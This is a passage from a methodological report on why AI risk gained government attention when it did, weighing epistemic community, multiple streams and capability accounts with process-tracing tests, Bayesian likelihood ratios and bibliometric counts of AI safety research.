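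Whether AI risk had an epistemic community depends on how much agreement the theory requires. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, a study from the same special issue as Haas's essay, described the American arms-control community as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. If factions are enough, AI risk probably had a community by about 2017, and the theory has to account for the six years before governments acted. Löblová would answer that governments had no demand for advice until 2023. But ChatGPT is the most likely source of that new demand, in which case the capability account explains the timing and the community explains at most which experts officials consulted. If factions are not enough, governments acted in 2023 without a full epistemic community, and the theory explains even less.

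### The "AI safety epistemic community"

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that several overlapping groups merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". The groups shared an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). According to UCSC's (2025) announcement of a talk by Ahmed, members recruit people and produce knowledge at the same time, which they call "field-building".

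Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites where this happens: online community-building, the forecasting of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. The community-building includes web forums and careers advice that can lead a student from a reading group to a job in AI safety. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, they found that close-knit networks and a shared jargon gave the group influence, and that there was a risk of intellectual monoculture.

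Ahmed and colleagues use Haas's phrase in a different sense, defining an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This covers two of Haas's four criteria. It leaves out the other two, shared causal beliefs and a policy aim, as well as his requirement that outsiders recognise the members as experts. Their framework is epistemic culture, a term the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used in a 1999 book on how physicists and molecular biologists establish what they know. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to learn how a community maintains itself, whereas Haas wanted to know when governments follow experts' advice.

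A group can have a rich epistemic culture without having standing with any government. Tournament bridge players, for example, have forums, jargon, prizes and accepted ways of judging a bid, but governments don't seek their advice.

Confusing the two senses can make Haas's theory look weaker or stronger than it is. Ahmed and colleagues date the growth of a robust community to the early 2000s. If that were a community in Haas's sense, governments would have had experts to consult for about twenty years before they acted, which would count against his theory. Ahmed and colleagues also write that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the community for solutions, which a supporter of Haas could cite as confirmation. But they chose their four sites to show how the community works, and none of the sites is a ministry. In their abstract, published by Princeton CITP, they claim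 that members' spread through industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into the debate. Vepřek's group had people inside the Czech health ministry, but it lost its influence when the ministers changed.

Later writers have stretched the label further. *Whose Safety?* (2026) includes overlapping funding networks among the things that bind the AI safety community, although they are not among Haas's criteria. Shared funders may well explain why a group holds together, but they don't give officials a reason to believe its claims.

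### The circle and a way out of it

The lack of an epistemic community can't explain why AI risk was recognised late if "community" means only a network of experts who took the risk seriously. Such a network is already a form of recognition, so the explanation is circular. People who give this explanation usually mean that no such network existed until the 2010s or so.

The theory is most circular when used to explain the research field, because an organised field with shared methods and a practical purpose is very nearly what Haas meant by an epistemic community. It is more useful for explaining how governments responded, since experts can agree for years without ministers listening.

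Even Löblová comes close to circular reasoning once. She argues that health technology assessment reached the Czech agenda late because there was no Czech community to promote it, and she dates that community to around 2011, the year Vepřek became an adviser. But Czech specialists had founded a society for pharmacoeconomics, the study of whether medicines are worth their cost, in 2005, and a non-profit had hosted about one debate a year on health technology assessment since 2009. If either of these marks the start of the community, it existed years before the issue reached the agenda, and her explanation of the delay is much weaker.

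Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, similarly infers the community's political relevance from a US Senate working group's roadmap, which has a section on guarding against AI risks. The section shows that some senators were worried, but their worry could have come from a newspaper or a film.

An analyst can avoid circular reasoning by measuring agreement on everything except whether the danger is real. The analyst would collect all texts published over, say, three years that discuss machines escaping human control, including sceptical ones. Coders who don't know the hypothesis would record each author's values, the causal steps they describe, the evidence they would accept, and the measures they recommend. The score would be how much more often two authors agree on these points than expected by chance. To measure recognised expertise, the analyst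 would count only posts and prizes earned for other work, so that nobody's standing depends on their view of AI risk. Co-authorship, bibliographic coupling and mailing-list records can show separately whether the authors formed a network.

The threshold for counting a group as an epistemic community should come from outside AI, for example from the level of agreement among ozone scientists before governments began to negotiate. By this measure, people could recognise the danger without forming a community, as the writers of the 1960s probably did, or form one that no government listened to. The score for 1965 would be unreliable because there were only a handful of authors, but the scores for 2005 and later should be usable.

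Two testable predictions follow, and the first concerns timing. The analyst lists the network's members from publications up to the end of 2021 and checks which governments had a member in a post or an advisory seat by then. Every government saw the release of ChatGPT a year later. If Haas is right, governments with such a member should have adopted their first measure on loss of control earlier than the rest, typically by six months or more. If both groups acted at about the same time, the community did not affect the timing. Britain and the United States had leading AI laboratories as well as experts, so the comparison should rest mainly on countries without such laboratories.

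The other prediction comes from Haas's remark that politics tends to decide when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Coders would take the proposals on AI risk that members published before ChatGPT's release and sort them by how far the members agreed on them. Since the release, governments should have adopted a larger share of the agreed proposals than of the disputed ones, even after controlling for what AI companies wanted. If governments adopted disputed proposals just as readily, expert agreement made no difference to them.

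## How to tell an explanation from a redescription

A prediction that comes true supports a theory only if the rival theories made that outcome less likely. Suppose that governments with an expert on AI risk in an advisory post acted six months before the rest, as Haas's theory implies. That is good evidence for the theory unless something else explains the head start, such as the governments that appoint these experts also being the ones that follow new technology most closely. Political scientists who study single cases judge such evidence either with a set of four rough tests or by calculating probabilities.

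### Four tests

The tests are part of process tracing, the single-case method that DeLeo and Chow used in Massachusetts. In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, the MIT political scientist Van Evera grades predictions by certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the theory is right, and unique if no other known theory makes it.

A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. If he was not, he is innocent, but being in town does not prove him guilty. The no-delay account of AI risk faces a hoop test because nobody can discount a warning without having heard it. If the letters and reading lists of the officials who funded AI research in the 1960s showed that they had never come across Wiener's or Good's argument, the account would fail for those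 officials. If they had come across it, the account would survive, but so would rival accounts.

A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun is probably guilty, but most murderers are never seen with one. For the no-delay account, the smoking gun could be a referee's report from 1970 that rejects a proposal on controlling intelligent machines on the grounds that machines can only do what people have put into them. Most referees' reports from 1970 have presumably been lost, so failing to find one would barely weaken the account. If the referee instead took the danger seriously but saw no workable method, the report would fit multiple streams theory better.

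A doubly decisive test uses a prediction that is both certain and unique. Film from a bank's security camera can provide such a test of who robbed the bank. The closest equivalent for AI risk would be a government's complete file on its first measure, from the first note to the minister's signature. It would show whether a version of the remedy came before the alarm, as Kingdon's theory predicts, or after it. Van Evera warns that such tests are rare.

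Most historical evidence is a "straw in the wind", meaning that the explanation it supports doesn't firmly predict it and other explanations could also account for it. For example, TIME's description of Wiener as a prophet is weak evidence for the no-delay account, because it shows that he was famous but not that readers understood the danger.

Andrew Bennett writes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that a hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, while passing a smoking-gun test is enough to sustain it. Mahoney points out that in practice there may be considerable doubt about either inference, and then both become straw-in-the-wind tests. In the case of the 1960s officials, a reading list that leaves out Good's paper proves little unless the historian knows that the list is complete.

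### Putting numbers on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think researchers can do without the four labels, because evidence supports a hypothesis by degree. They use Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a new fact should change someone's confidence. For two rival hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a piece of evidence $E$, the rule is:

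$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The posterior odds, on the left, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The posterior odds are how much more plausible $H_1$ is than $H_2$ given the evidence, and the prior odds are the same comparison without the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if $H_1$ were true, divided by its probability if $H_2$ were true.

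Suppose a historian compares multiple streams theory with the capability account, starting from even odds (all numbers here are illustrative). She finds that a government's first measure on AI risk existed in draft before ChatGPT. She gives such a draft a probability of 0.6 if multiple streams is right, because under that theory people develop remedies first and attach them to problems later. She gives it 0.3 if capability alone drove events, because officials keep drafts on all sorts of subjects. The ratio is 0.6/0.3, or 2, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of multiple streams.

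She then finds that the minister responsible had taken office within the previous year. Ministers change so often that she gives this a probability of 0.5 under multiple streams and 0.4 under the capability account. The ratio of 1.25 raises the odds to 2.5 to 1, so the probability of multiple streams is now 2.5/3.5, or about 71%.

Next she counts newspaper articles and finds that coverage of AI rose steeply after ChatGPT. That rise was almost certain under both accounts, so she assigns it a probability of 0.9 under each. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 2.5 to 1 however many articles she has counted.

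Her result still depends on her prior odds. A reader who first thought the capability account four times as plausible as multiple streams would end with odds of 2.5 to 4 for multiple streams, or a probability of about 38%. Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own prior odds.

Fairfield and Charman express the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They take the measure from I. J. Good, the statistician who wrote about the ultraintelligent machine. The historian's combined ratio of 2.5 is about 4 decibels. In acoustics, the smallest change people notice is roughly 3 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. To reach that, she would need about 15 separate findings in total, all pointing the same way and as informative on average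 as her first two.

The four tests correspond to different pairs of probabilities. These figures are illustrative too.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the account is true | Chance if the rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 1/40 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.8 |
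| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 1/99 |

Calculating probabilities can show that a label overstates the strength of evidence. Bennett illustrated a "smoking gun" with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. Fairfield and Charman reply that this ratio is only 6 decibels, which is noticeable but too weak to be called a smoking gun.

They also acknowledge that nobody has a procedure for turning an interview or a letter into a probability, and that putting a number on a vague judgement can make it look precise. Their full analysis of a single case ran longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. They think the method is most useful when scholars disagree, because it shows whether the disagreement is about starting assumptions or a particular piece of evidence.

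### Choosing the rival

The single case was a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. Government informants told her that the ruling coalition had discussed abolishing the subsidy several times before but had given up each time because the right resisted.

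Fairfield and Charman judged that this testimony favoured her explanation by 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, over the idea that Chile's consensual institutions had produced the agreement, because those institutions had not changed in the meantime. They judged that it favoured her explanation by only 3 decibels, or 2 to 1, over the idea that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

Comparing multiple streams theory with another explanation is useful only if the analyst names that explanation, because a finding that counts heavily against the epistemic community account may not affect the capability account at all.

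The calculation also assumes that only one of the hypotheses is true, but several causes may have contributed to the recognition of AI risk. David Collier accepts in his *2019 Addendum* (2019) to his article on process tracing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat each combination of causes as a separate hypothesis. One such hypothesis for 2023 is that better machines determined when governments acted and an expert network determined what they did. It predicts that governments acted at about the same time and mostly adopted measures on which the experts already agreed. Neither the capability account nor Haas's theory makes both predictions on its own.

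### What flexibility costs

Suppose that multiple streams theory, loosely applied, allows a policy window to open in any one of ten years and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Each year then gets a probability of 0.1. Suppose that a rival account gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two of those years. If the government acts in one of those two years, that outcome was five times as probable under the rival account (0.5/0.1), so it favours that account. If the government acts in any of the other eight, the outcome rules out the rival account but is still consistent with multiple streams theory.

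Similarly, in the Chilean case, the idea that wealthy Chileans had less to lose did not clearly explain why the subsidy would end in 2005 rather than a few years earlier or later, so Fairfield and Charman marked it down by 3 decibels.

Van Evera uses the term "omni-predictions" for predictions that every possible event would fulfil. His example is a religious theory in which happy outcomes are God's reward, disasters are punishments and cruelties are tests of faith. He objects that no evidence can count against such a theory. An account that would have fitted any history equally well has to spread its probability over all of them, so it loses support whenever a more specific rival turns out to be right. Researchers can therefore estimate how much support a redescription loses, provided they have a more specific rival to compare it with.

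An analyst who names the year afterwards can get a perfect fit, but that fit does not single out one hypothesis. The hypothesis that the window opened in 2023 and in no other year fits the facts perfectly, so its likelihood is 1. But *Preregistration, promises and pitfalls, continued v2* (2024) points out that many rival hypotheses can fit the same data perfectly.

Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, show that a hypothesis tailored to fit the evidence has a lower prior probability. A stranger at a party shuffles a pack of cards, and you draw the six of spades. If he is a magician with a trick pack that forces that card, the draw was close to certain, whereas with an honest pack its probability was 1 in 52. But before the draw, you had no reason to expect the six of spades rather than any other forced card. There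 are 52 equally plausible trick-pack hypotheses, so each can have only 1/52 of the prior probability that he is a magician, which cancels the advantage of the better fit.

In the same way, "the window opened in 2023" is one of ten versions of the loose theory, so it gets a tenth of that theory's prior probability. It predicts 2023 with probability 1, and a tenth times 1 is 0.1, the same probability the loose theory gave 2023. The committed account's prior probability must also be reduced if its supporters chose its two years after seeing what happened. To keep the account's advantage, they need a reason for those years that does not depend on the outcome, such as a stated level of machine performance at which attention should rise.

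If analysts count every startling AI result as a policy window, multiple streams theory and the capability account give the same probability of recognition for each date, so no amount of data on timing can distinguish between them.

### What each account predicts

The table gives each account in a form that could turn out to be wrong, assuming that account is the main explanation of the delay.

| Account | Citations of early warnings | News coverage | Conference programmes | Archives |
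|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Rise once researchers have a usable method and new money or organisers | Peaks last only when politicians already have a proposal to discuss | Sessions increase in steps after new funding or a new organiser | Drafts of the remedy predate the alarm, and earlier attempts lacked one of the conditions |
| Epistemic community | A cluster of authors cite one another before outsiders cite them | Reporters adopt the network's explanation of the danger before ministers do | The same people meet regularly and agree on a list of problems before governments consult them | Officials ask members for advice and repeat their reasoning |
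| Capability | Rise after advances in AI, even among authors with no links to one another | Peaks follow new systems, whoever is campaigning | Sessions increase after advances, even under the same funders and organisers | Officials give a new system as their reason for acting |
| No delay | Early citations include critics who give reasons | Early reports of the warning come with rebuttals | Early panels debate the danger and dismiss it | Letters and reviews weigh the warning and reject it |
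| Where two accounts coincide | Multiple streams and capability, if money and methods arrive soon after an advance | Multiple streams and capability, if a new system appears when a proposal is ready | Multiple streams and epistemic community, if the network's members become the organisers | Epistemic community and capability, if a new system is what makes officials seek advice |

The capability and no-delay accounts can also lead to the same prediction from about 2012 onwards. If early readers dismissed the danger because machines were weak, attention should have grown as machines improved, whichever account is right. The accounts differ mainly over the earlier decades. The no-delay account requires that people considered the warnings and at least occasionally wrote down their reasons for dismissing them. The capability account doesn't require anyone to have thought about the warnings, so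 a lack of written discussion fits it well.

News coverage is probably the least useful source for telling the accounts apart, since a famous new system prompts everybody to comment at once. Archives are the most useful because they can contain people's reasons, but they are also the slowest to search and the most likely to have gaps. Citations and conference programmes can distinguish the multiple streams account from the capability account only in periods when one cause changed without the other, such as a year with a striking result but the same funders and organisers as before.

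### One history with many possible causes

The world has come to take AI risk seriously only once. Deep learning, *Superintelligence*, the technical agenda and ChatGPT all came before governments acted, so the dates alone cannot show which of them mattered.

Van Evera recommends looking for the steps between a cause and its effect. If an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by setting off global forest fires, there should be soot in 65-million-year-old sediment around the world. If an expert network that existed before the event led to a government measure on AI risk after it, the equivalent evidence would be an official's memorandum, written in between, that sets out the experts' argument.

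He also asks whether the cause works in general. A rooster's crow did not cause this morning's sunrise, because roosters don't cause sunrises. The history of AI risk cannot show whether expert networks generally influence governments, so researchers have to look at other cases, and choosing those cases badly can invalidate the test.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

A researcher who studies only issues that reached a government's agenda can't tell whether policy entrepreneurs helped put them there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 of the 20 issues that reached the agenda had an entrepreneur, and so did 180 of the 200 that didn't. The rate is 90% in both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and having an entrepreneur made no difference. A researcher who looked only at the 20 successes could mistake the 18 entrepreneurs for strong support for Kingdon's theory.

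Van Evera includes choosing cases where the outcome is abundant among his methods for making theories, because causes stand out in such cases, but not among his methods for testing them. Historians of AI risk have a related selection problem, since they read Turing, Wiener and Good partly because later writers revived them. A warning from 1955 that nobody picked up again would be just as relevant to a theory of attention, but much harder to find.

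Journals also select studies by their results. In *Of Bias and Blind Selection*, Jacobs (2019) examined 58 articles published in leading journals in 2015 that used qualitative evidence, alone or alongside other methods. None reported that its main hypothesis had failed, and only one drew attention to an observation that went against its conclusions. Social scientists' hypotheses fail more often than that, so anyone reading a published case study in which a policy window explains everything should allow for the studies that nobody wrote up.

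### Counting one source twice

The Center for AI Safety's press release on the extinction statement and DW's report of it count as one piece of evidence about what the signatories thought, because both relay the same statement. If the statement has a likelihood ratio of 2, counting it separately in a press release, a news story and a later history would wrongly raise the ratio to 8.

Bayes' rule prevents double counting if researchers apply it properly. In an appendix to their 2018 article, Fairfield and Charman show that entering the same fact twice leaves the result unchanged, because "X and X" is equivalent to X. Partial repetition is harder to handle because each new probability has to allow for the evidence already used. The historian must therefore ask how likely the second source was, given the first. In the Chilean study, a finance official and the former president both told Fairfield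 that the appeal to equality had forced the right to act. The two had presumably talked to each other, so she and Charman treated their statements as a single item of evidence with a weight of 10 decibels.

They also advise treating testimony as the fact that a person said something, leaving open whether it is true. This matters for AI risk because much of the evidence about who persuaded whom will come from the people who did the persuading. A campaigner would probably claim in her memoir that her briefing changed a minister's mind if it had, and quite possibly if it had not. Her claim therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, whereas a note saying the same thing by an official with no stake in the campaign could have a much higher one.

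### Predictions written after the event

Everyone writing about AI risk today knows that governments acted in 2023. Nosek (2017) distinguishes prediction from postdiction, which means forming a hypothesis from observations already made, and argues that hindsight bias makes it hard for researchers to keep the two apart. He recommends preregistration, in which researchers define their questions and analysis plan before they observe the outcome.

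Fairfield and Charman disagree, at least for qualitative research. In their view, the strength of evidence does not depend on when somebody learned of it. Physicists devised quantum mechanics to explain facts they already knew, and those facts still supported it. A hypothesis that someone thought of after seeing the evidence (post hoc) is not necessarily arbitrary or needlessly complicated (ad hoc). Fairfield and Charman trust readers to notice when an author has overrated a favourite explanation.

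They are right about the logic, but their remedy requires a lot from readers. A researcher writing a case study chooses quotations from hundreds of documents, and readers see only those quotations. Jacobs's 58 articles suggest that reviewers do not catch this often enough. Fixed rules are most useful where researchers make many small choices and readers cannot see the rejected options.

Counting articles, citations and conference sessions involves many choices, such as which search terms to use. Jacobs gives the chance of at least one falsely significant result in $k$ attempts as $1 - 0.95^k$, using the usual 5% threshold. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated sets of search terms on a newspaper database would have a 64% chance of finding a statistically significant pattern where there is none.

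### What rules fixed in advance can do

For AI risk, a useful set of rules would specify which words mark an article as being about loss of control rather than unemployment or faulty robots, and which conferences and newspapers to search. It would also define an advance in AI, a new source of funding and a change of organiser, and set how soon after each one a rise in attention must come to count as evidence for that explanation. Coders should work on texts with the dates removed, since a coder who sees "2023" knows what the theories predict. The researchers should also write down the likelihood ratios they expect, so that they cannot later dismiss an awkward result as uninformative.

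Jacobs sets three conditions for such rules to be credible. The researcher must not have been able to see the evidence beforehand, the new evidence must be independent of the old, and the rules must be precise. Citations, news coverage, conference programmes and archives meet these conditions to different degrees.

Readers can't easily verify that a prediction about citation counts came before the data, because anyone can look up the counts for Good's paper in a minute and readers have only the researcher's word that he did not. News data have nearly the same problem. Conference programmes are also public, but classifying thousands of session titles takes so much work that a researcher can plausibly fix the rules before knowing the result. Unreleased archives are the best source for this purpose. *Elementary, My Dear PAP?*, a blog post on preregistering historical research, notes that a plan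 dated before the records come out removes the suspicion that the author has already looked at them. Government papers about 2023 that are still closed are therefore valuable, but only if researchers register their predictions before the papers open.

Independent evidence is harder to find. A researcher who already knows that the number of papers on AI risk grew after 2014 learns little from finding that workshops grew too, since the same people produced both. Holding back some of the evidence helps. For example, the researcher could develop the rules on one country's newspapers and then apply them unchanged to another's.

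Precise rules work least well for the contents of letters and minutes. Fairfield and Charman discuss a plan for testing whether a government cut taxes to stimulate demand, which would have counted prominent mentions of Keynesian economics in cabinet records as support. A finance minister who used Keynes to justify the cut would satisfy that rule, but so would a cabinet that mentioned Keynes to ridicule him. A rule that counted every mention of human extinction in a minister's papers would likewise include mentions that dismissed the risk.

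Researchers can decide in advance which archive boxes they will open and which people they will look for. After reading a letter, they should quote the relevant passage in full and give its probability under each account, so that readers who disagree can change the number. These steps cannot recover discarded letters or distinguish between two accounts that predict the same thing.

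## What citation data show

Citations are the easiest evidence in this report to collect because databases already link each publication to the works it cites. Since 2020, at least eight bibliometric studies, which analyse publications statistically, have counted the literature on AI safety or related subjects. Their totals range from 129 to about 45,000 documents, and they date the start of rapid growth anywhere from 2015 to 2024. Anyone using these studies to date the recognition of AI risk first needs to know why they differ so much.

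### A map of research on global catastrophe

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study, and it covers more than AI. In July 2024 the researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The first phrase usually means a danger that could kill a large fraction of humanity, and the second means a danger of extinction or something about as bad.

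Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Suppose two papers both cite *Superintelligence* and an obscute technical report. If 200 documents in the collection cite the book but only these two cite the report, sharing the report is much stronger evidence that the papers have a subject in common. They allowed for this with fractional counting, which divides each shared work's contribution to a link by the number of times the collection cites that work. The book would add 1/200 to the link between the two papers, and the report would add 1/2.

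Software then grouped the documents into clusters. The team discarded documents that shared almost no references with the rest and voted to exclude clusters on other subjects, including those with papers that used "existential risk" in connection with a person's illness. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of the search results, in ten clusters. One contains the field's foundational texts. The others cover AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology.

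Output grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These counts still include some irrelevant papers, but a separate collection hand-tagged by researchers shows the same trend. The total dipped in 2020, when only the pandemic cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people who normally studied other dangers switched to COVID-19. If so, a focusing event can redirect a research field within months, at least when its members already work on catastrophes.

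AI is the largest topic by number of papers, with climate change close behind. The AI cluster also shares an unusually large number of references with the foundations cluster, probably because many of the field's first scholars were interested in AI and cited work on it. This mildly supports the epistemic community account, since writers on AI risk draw on a common set of texts. But the measure pools all years, so it can't show whether a small circle cited one another before outsiders joined in. Authorship is evidence against the account, because no small group dominates the AI cluster in the way that one dominates the foundations cluster.

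Foundations and governance dominated the literature up to 2010, and the clusters' proportions have stayed fairly similar since then. The paper discusses this result only briefly, but it is the most useful one for comparing the accounts. If progress in AI had been drawing researchers in, AI's share should have risen after 2012, because machines were improving faster than most of the other dangers were getting worse. Instead, the clusters grew at roughly the same rate. New institutes, donors and popular books could have caused this, because they promoted concern about catastrophes in general.

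This counts against the capability account, though probably with a likelihood ratio of at most 2. A machine-learning researcher who became worried about AI in 2016 was more likely to write about "AI safety" than "existential risk", and the search would have missed such a paper.

### Why the totals disagree

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in research since 2015. They searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019 on eleven topics, adjusting their queries until about 90% of the results in a sample were relevant. The topics included privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability, so most of the papers have little to do with machines escaping control. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems", a method of reasoning with vague categories, among their keywords.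 Work on making models understandable accounted for most of the growth. The topics closest to Wiener's two warnings, reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can stop a running system), still had few papers in 2019.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched the Scopus database for only two phrases, "AI safety" and "safe AI". They found 608 documents up to June 2025. The earliest dates from 1995, the next from 2011, and no year before 2017 has more than three.

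| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2 | 10 | 19 | 31 | 38 | 47 | 45 | 86 | 198 |

The 608 publications in the table are described as the most cited. If less-cited publications were left out, the table undercounts recent years, because new papers have had less time to be cited.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, instead tried to capture every article that anyone might call AI safety research. It trained a machine-learning model to identify these articles among those with English titles and abstracts. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and annual output grew by 312% over that period, with an especially large jump in 2023.

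Bernardelli and Giudici (2025), in *AI Risk Management*, searched Scopus titles and keywords for "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk". They found 129 documents, including 9 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and 53 from 2024. They use "risk" to cover model failures, discrimination and job losses as well as existential threats, and several of the most cited papers they found are about how organisations should manage AI.

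| Study | What it searched for | Documents | When growth took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | "Global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" | 3,437 before filtering | Rising since about 2010 |
| Juric and colleagues | Eleven topics, from ethics to reward hacking | Several thousand | 2015 |
| Azmi and colleagues | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 | 2017, and again in 2023 |
| ETO | Anything a trained model classed as AI safety | About 45,000 | Rising since 2018, with a jump in 2023 |
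| Bernardelli and Giudici | "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk" | 129 | 2023 |

The totals mean very little on their own, but growth over the same years is a more reliable measure. Azmi and colleagues found 266 documents from 2018 to 2023, while ETO found about 170 times as many for the same period. Yet in both studies, annual output rose four- to fivefold between 2018 and 2023.

The starting dates are less reliable, because they depend on when people began to use a phrase. Use of "AI safety" in Scopus rose sharply in 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put the phrase in a well-known title. Some of the researchers counted in 2017 may have been doing work that they would have called robustness or verification two years earlier, and a count of the phrase can't distinguish them from people who had taken up a new subject.

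### Warnings in other words

All these searches depend on words or definitions from recent decades. Jehn and colleagues trace the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and credit a 2008 book he co-edited with making "global catastrophic risk" prominent. A search for either phrase cannot find worries written down before the phrase was used that way.

Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" and "the survival of man". According to the subtitle of Wiener's article, learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". A safety researcher today would recognise the problem in both texts at once, but a search for "AI safety", "AI risk" or "existential risk" would almost certainly miss them.

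The delay is therefore partly an artifact of the data. A historian who searched only for modern phrases would find almost nothing before 2000, whether scientists in the 1960s had ignored the danger or argued about it often. That result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the capability account and the no-delay account.

Searches for modern terms can also return irrelevant papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro give the example of "alignment", which can mean making a system's goals match human values or lining up two images. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and judge the meaning from context.

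Historians could use a similar method on older texts, but they would have to train the model on passages from each decade. They could also search for period terms such as "thinking machines" and "mechanical brains". Or they could start from Turing, Wiener and Good, collect everything that cites them, and then collect everything those works cite. This finds worried authors whatever words they used, but it misses anyone who cited nobody, as was usual in magazines of the 1950s.

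Whichever method they choose, researchers can test it by building the search without using Wiener's 1960 article or Good's paper, then seeing whether it finds them. If it doesn't, its failure to find other work from the 1960s is very weak evidence that there was none.

### Allowing for the growth of AI research

The number of papers on almost any AI topic has risen steeply because the total number of AI papers has. To see whether a topic is gaining attention relative to others, researchers divide the number of papers on it by the total number of AI papers published that year.

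*Whose Safety?* does this for 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose about 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while the conferences' total output rose about 2.9-fold, from 6,946 papers to 20,160. Safety's share of papers therefore rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. It was still only 1.5% in 2023 and reached 4.0% in 2024.

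Measuring safety as a share of AI research removes about two-thirds of the apparent growth, but what remains is still large. An impressive machine attracts researchers to every part of AI, which by itself would raise the raw count of safety papers but leave safety's share unchanged. For that share to grow, something must have attracted people to safety in particular. It could have been a frightening machine, or new jobs and grants.

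Safety's measured share of AI research depends as much on the denominator as on the search terms. ETO puts it at about 2% of all AI research, despite using a much broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro. Its data end in 2023, before the steepest growth, and cover articles of every kind, including the many that apply existing AI methods to medicine or engineering. The 6.4% figure covers leading conferences in 2025 and probably overstates safety's share of AI research as a whole.

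Neither figure measures attention to the risk that people lose control of AI or that it causes a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro sorted their 2,182 safety papers by main subject, and 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. That is about one in 2,500 of all the papers at these conferences.

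The figure of 28 is too low an estimate of how many researchers worry about catastrophe. Another 113 papers were on scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check), and some interpretability researchers hope to detect machines that deceive their users. An author may also leave the motive out of an abstract because reviewers care more about the result. But treating the growth of "AI safety" as the moment when scientists recognised AI risk means assuming motives that most of the abstracts do not state.

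### How to measure a paper's sleep

The studies so far count publications on a subject. Others track a single paper's citations over time to see whether it was a "sleeping beauty", the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan's term for a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) uses "prince" for whatever wakes such a paper, typically a later paper that cites it and draws attention to it.

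Early definitions needed arbitrary cut-offs. One study of physics counted only papers from before 1961 with more than 250 citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a score they call the beauty coefficient. Write $c_t$ for the number of citations a paper receives in year $t$ after publication, and $t_m$ for the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line, $\ell_t$, from the count in the year of publication to the count in the peak year. The coefficient adds up the yearly gaps between the line and the actual counts, after dividing each gap by that year's count, or by 1 if the count is zero:

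$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}, \qquad \ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\, t$$

Suppose a paper receives 1, 0, 0, 1 and 10 citations in its first five years. A straight line from the first year's count to the fifth year's rises by 2.25 citations a year.

| Year $t$ | Citations $c_t$ | Line $\ell_t$ | Gap | Divide by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
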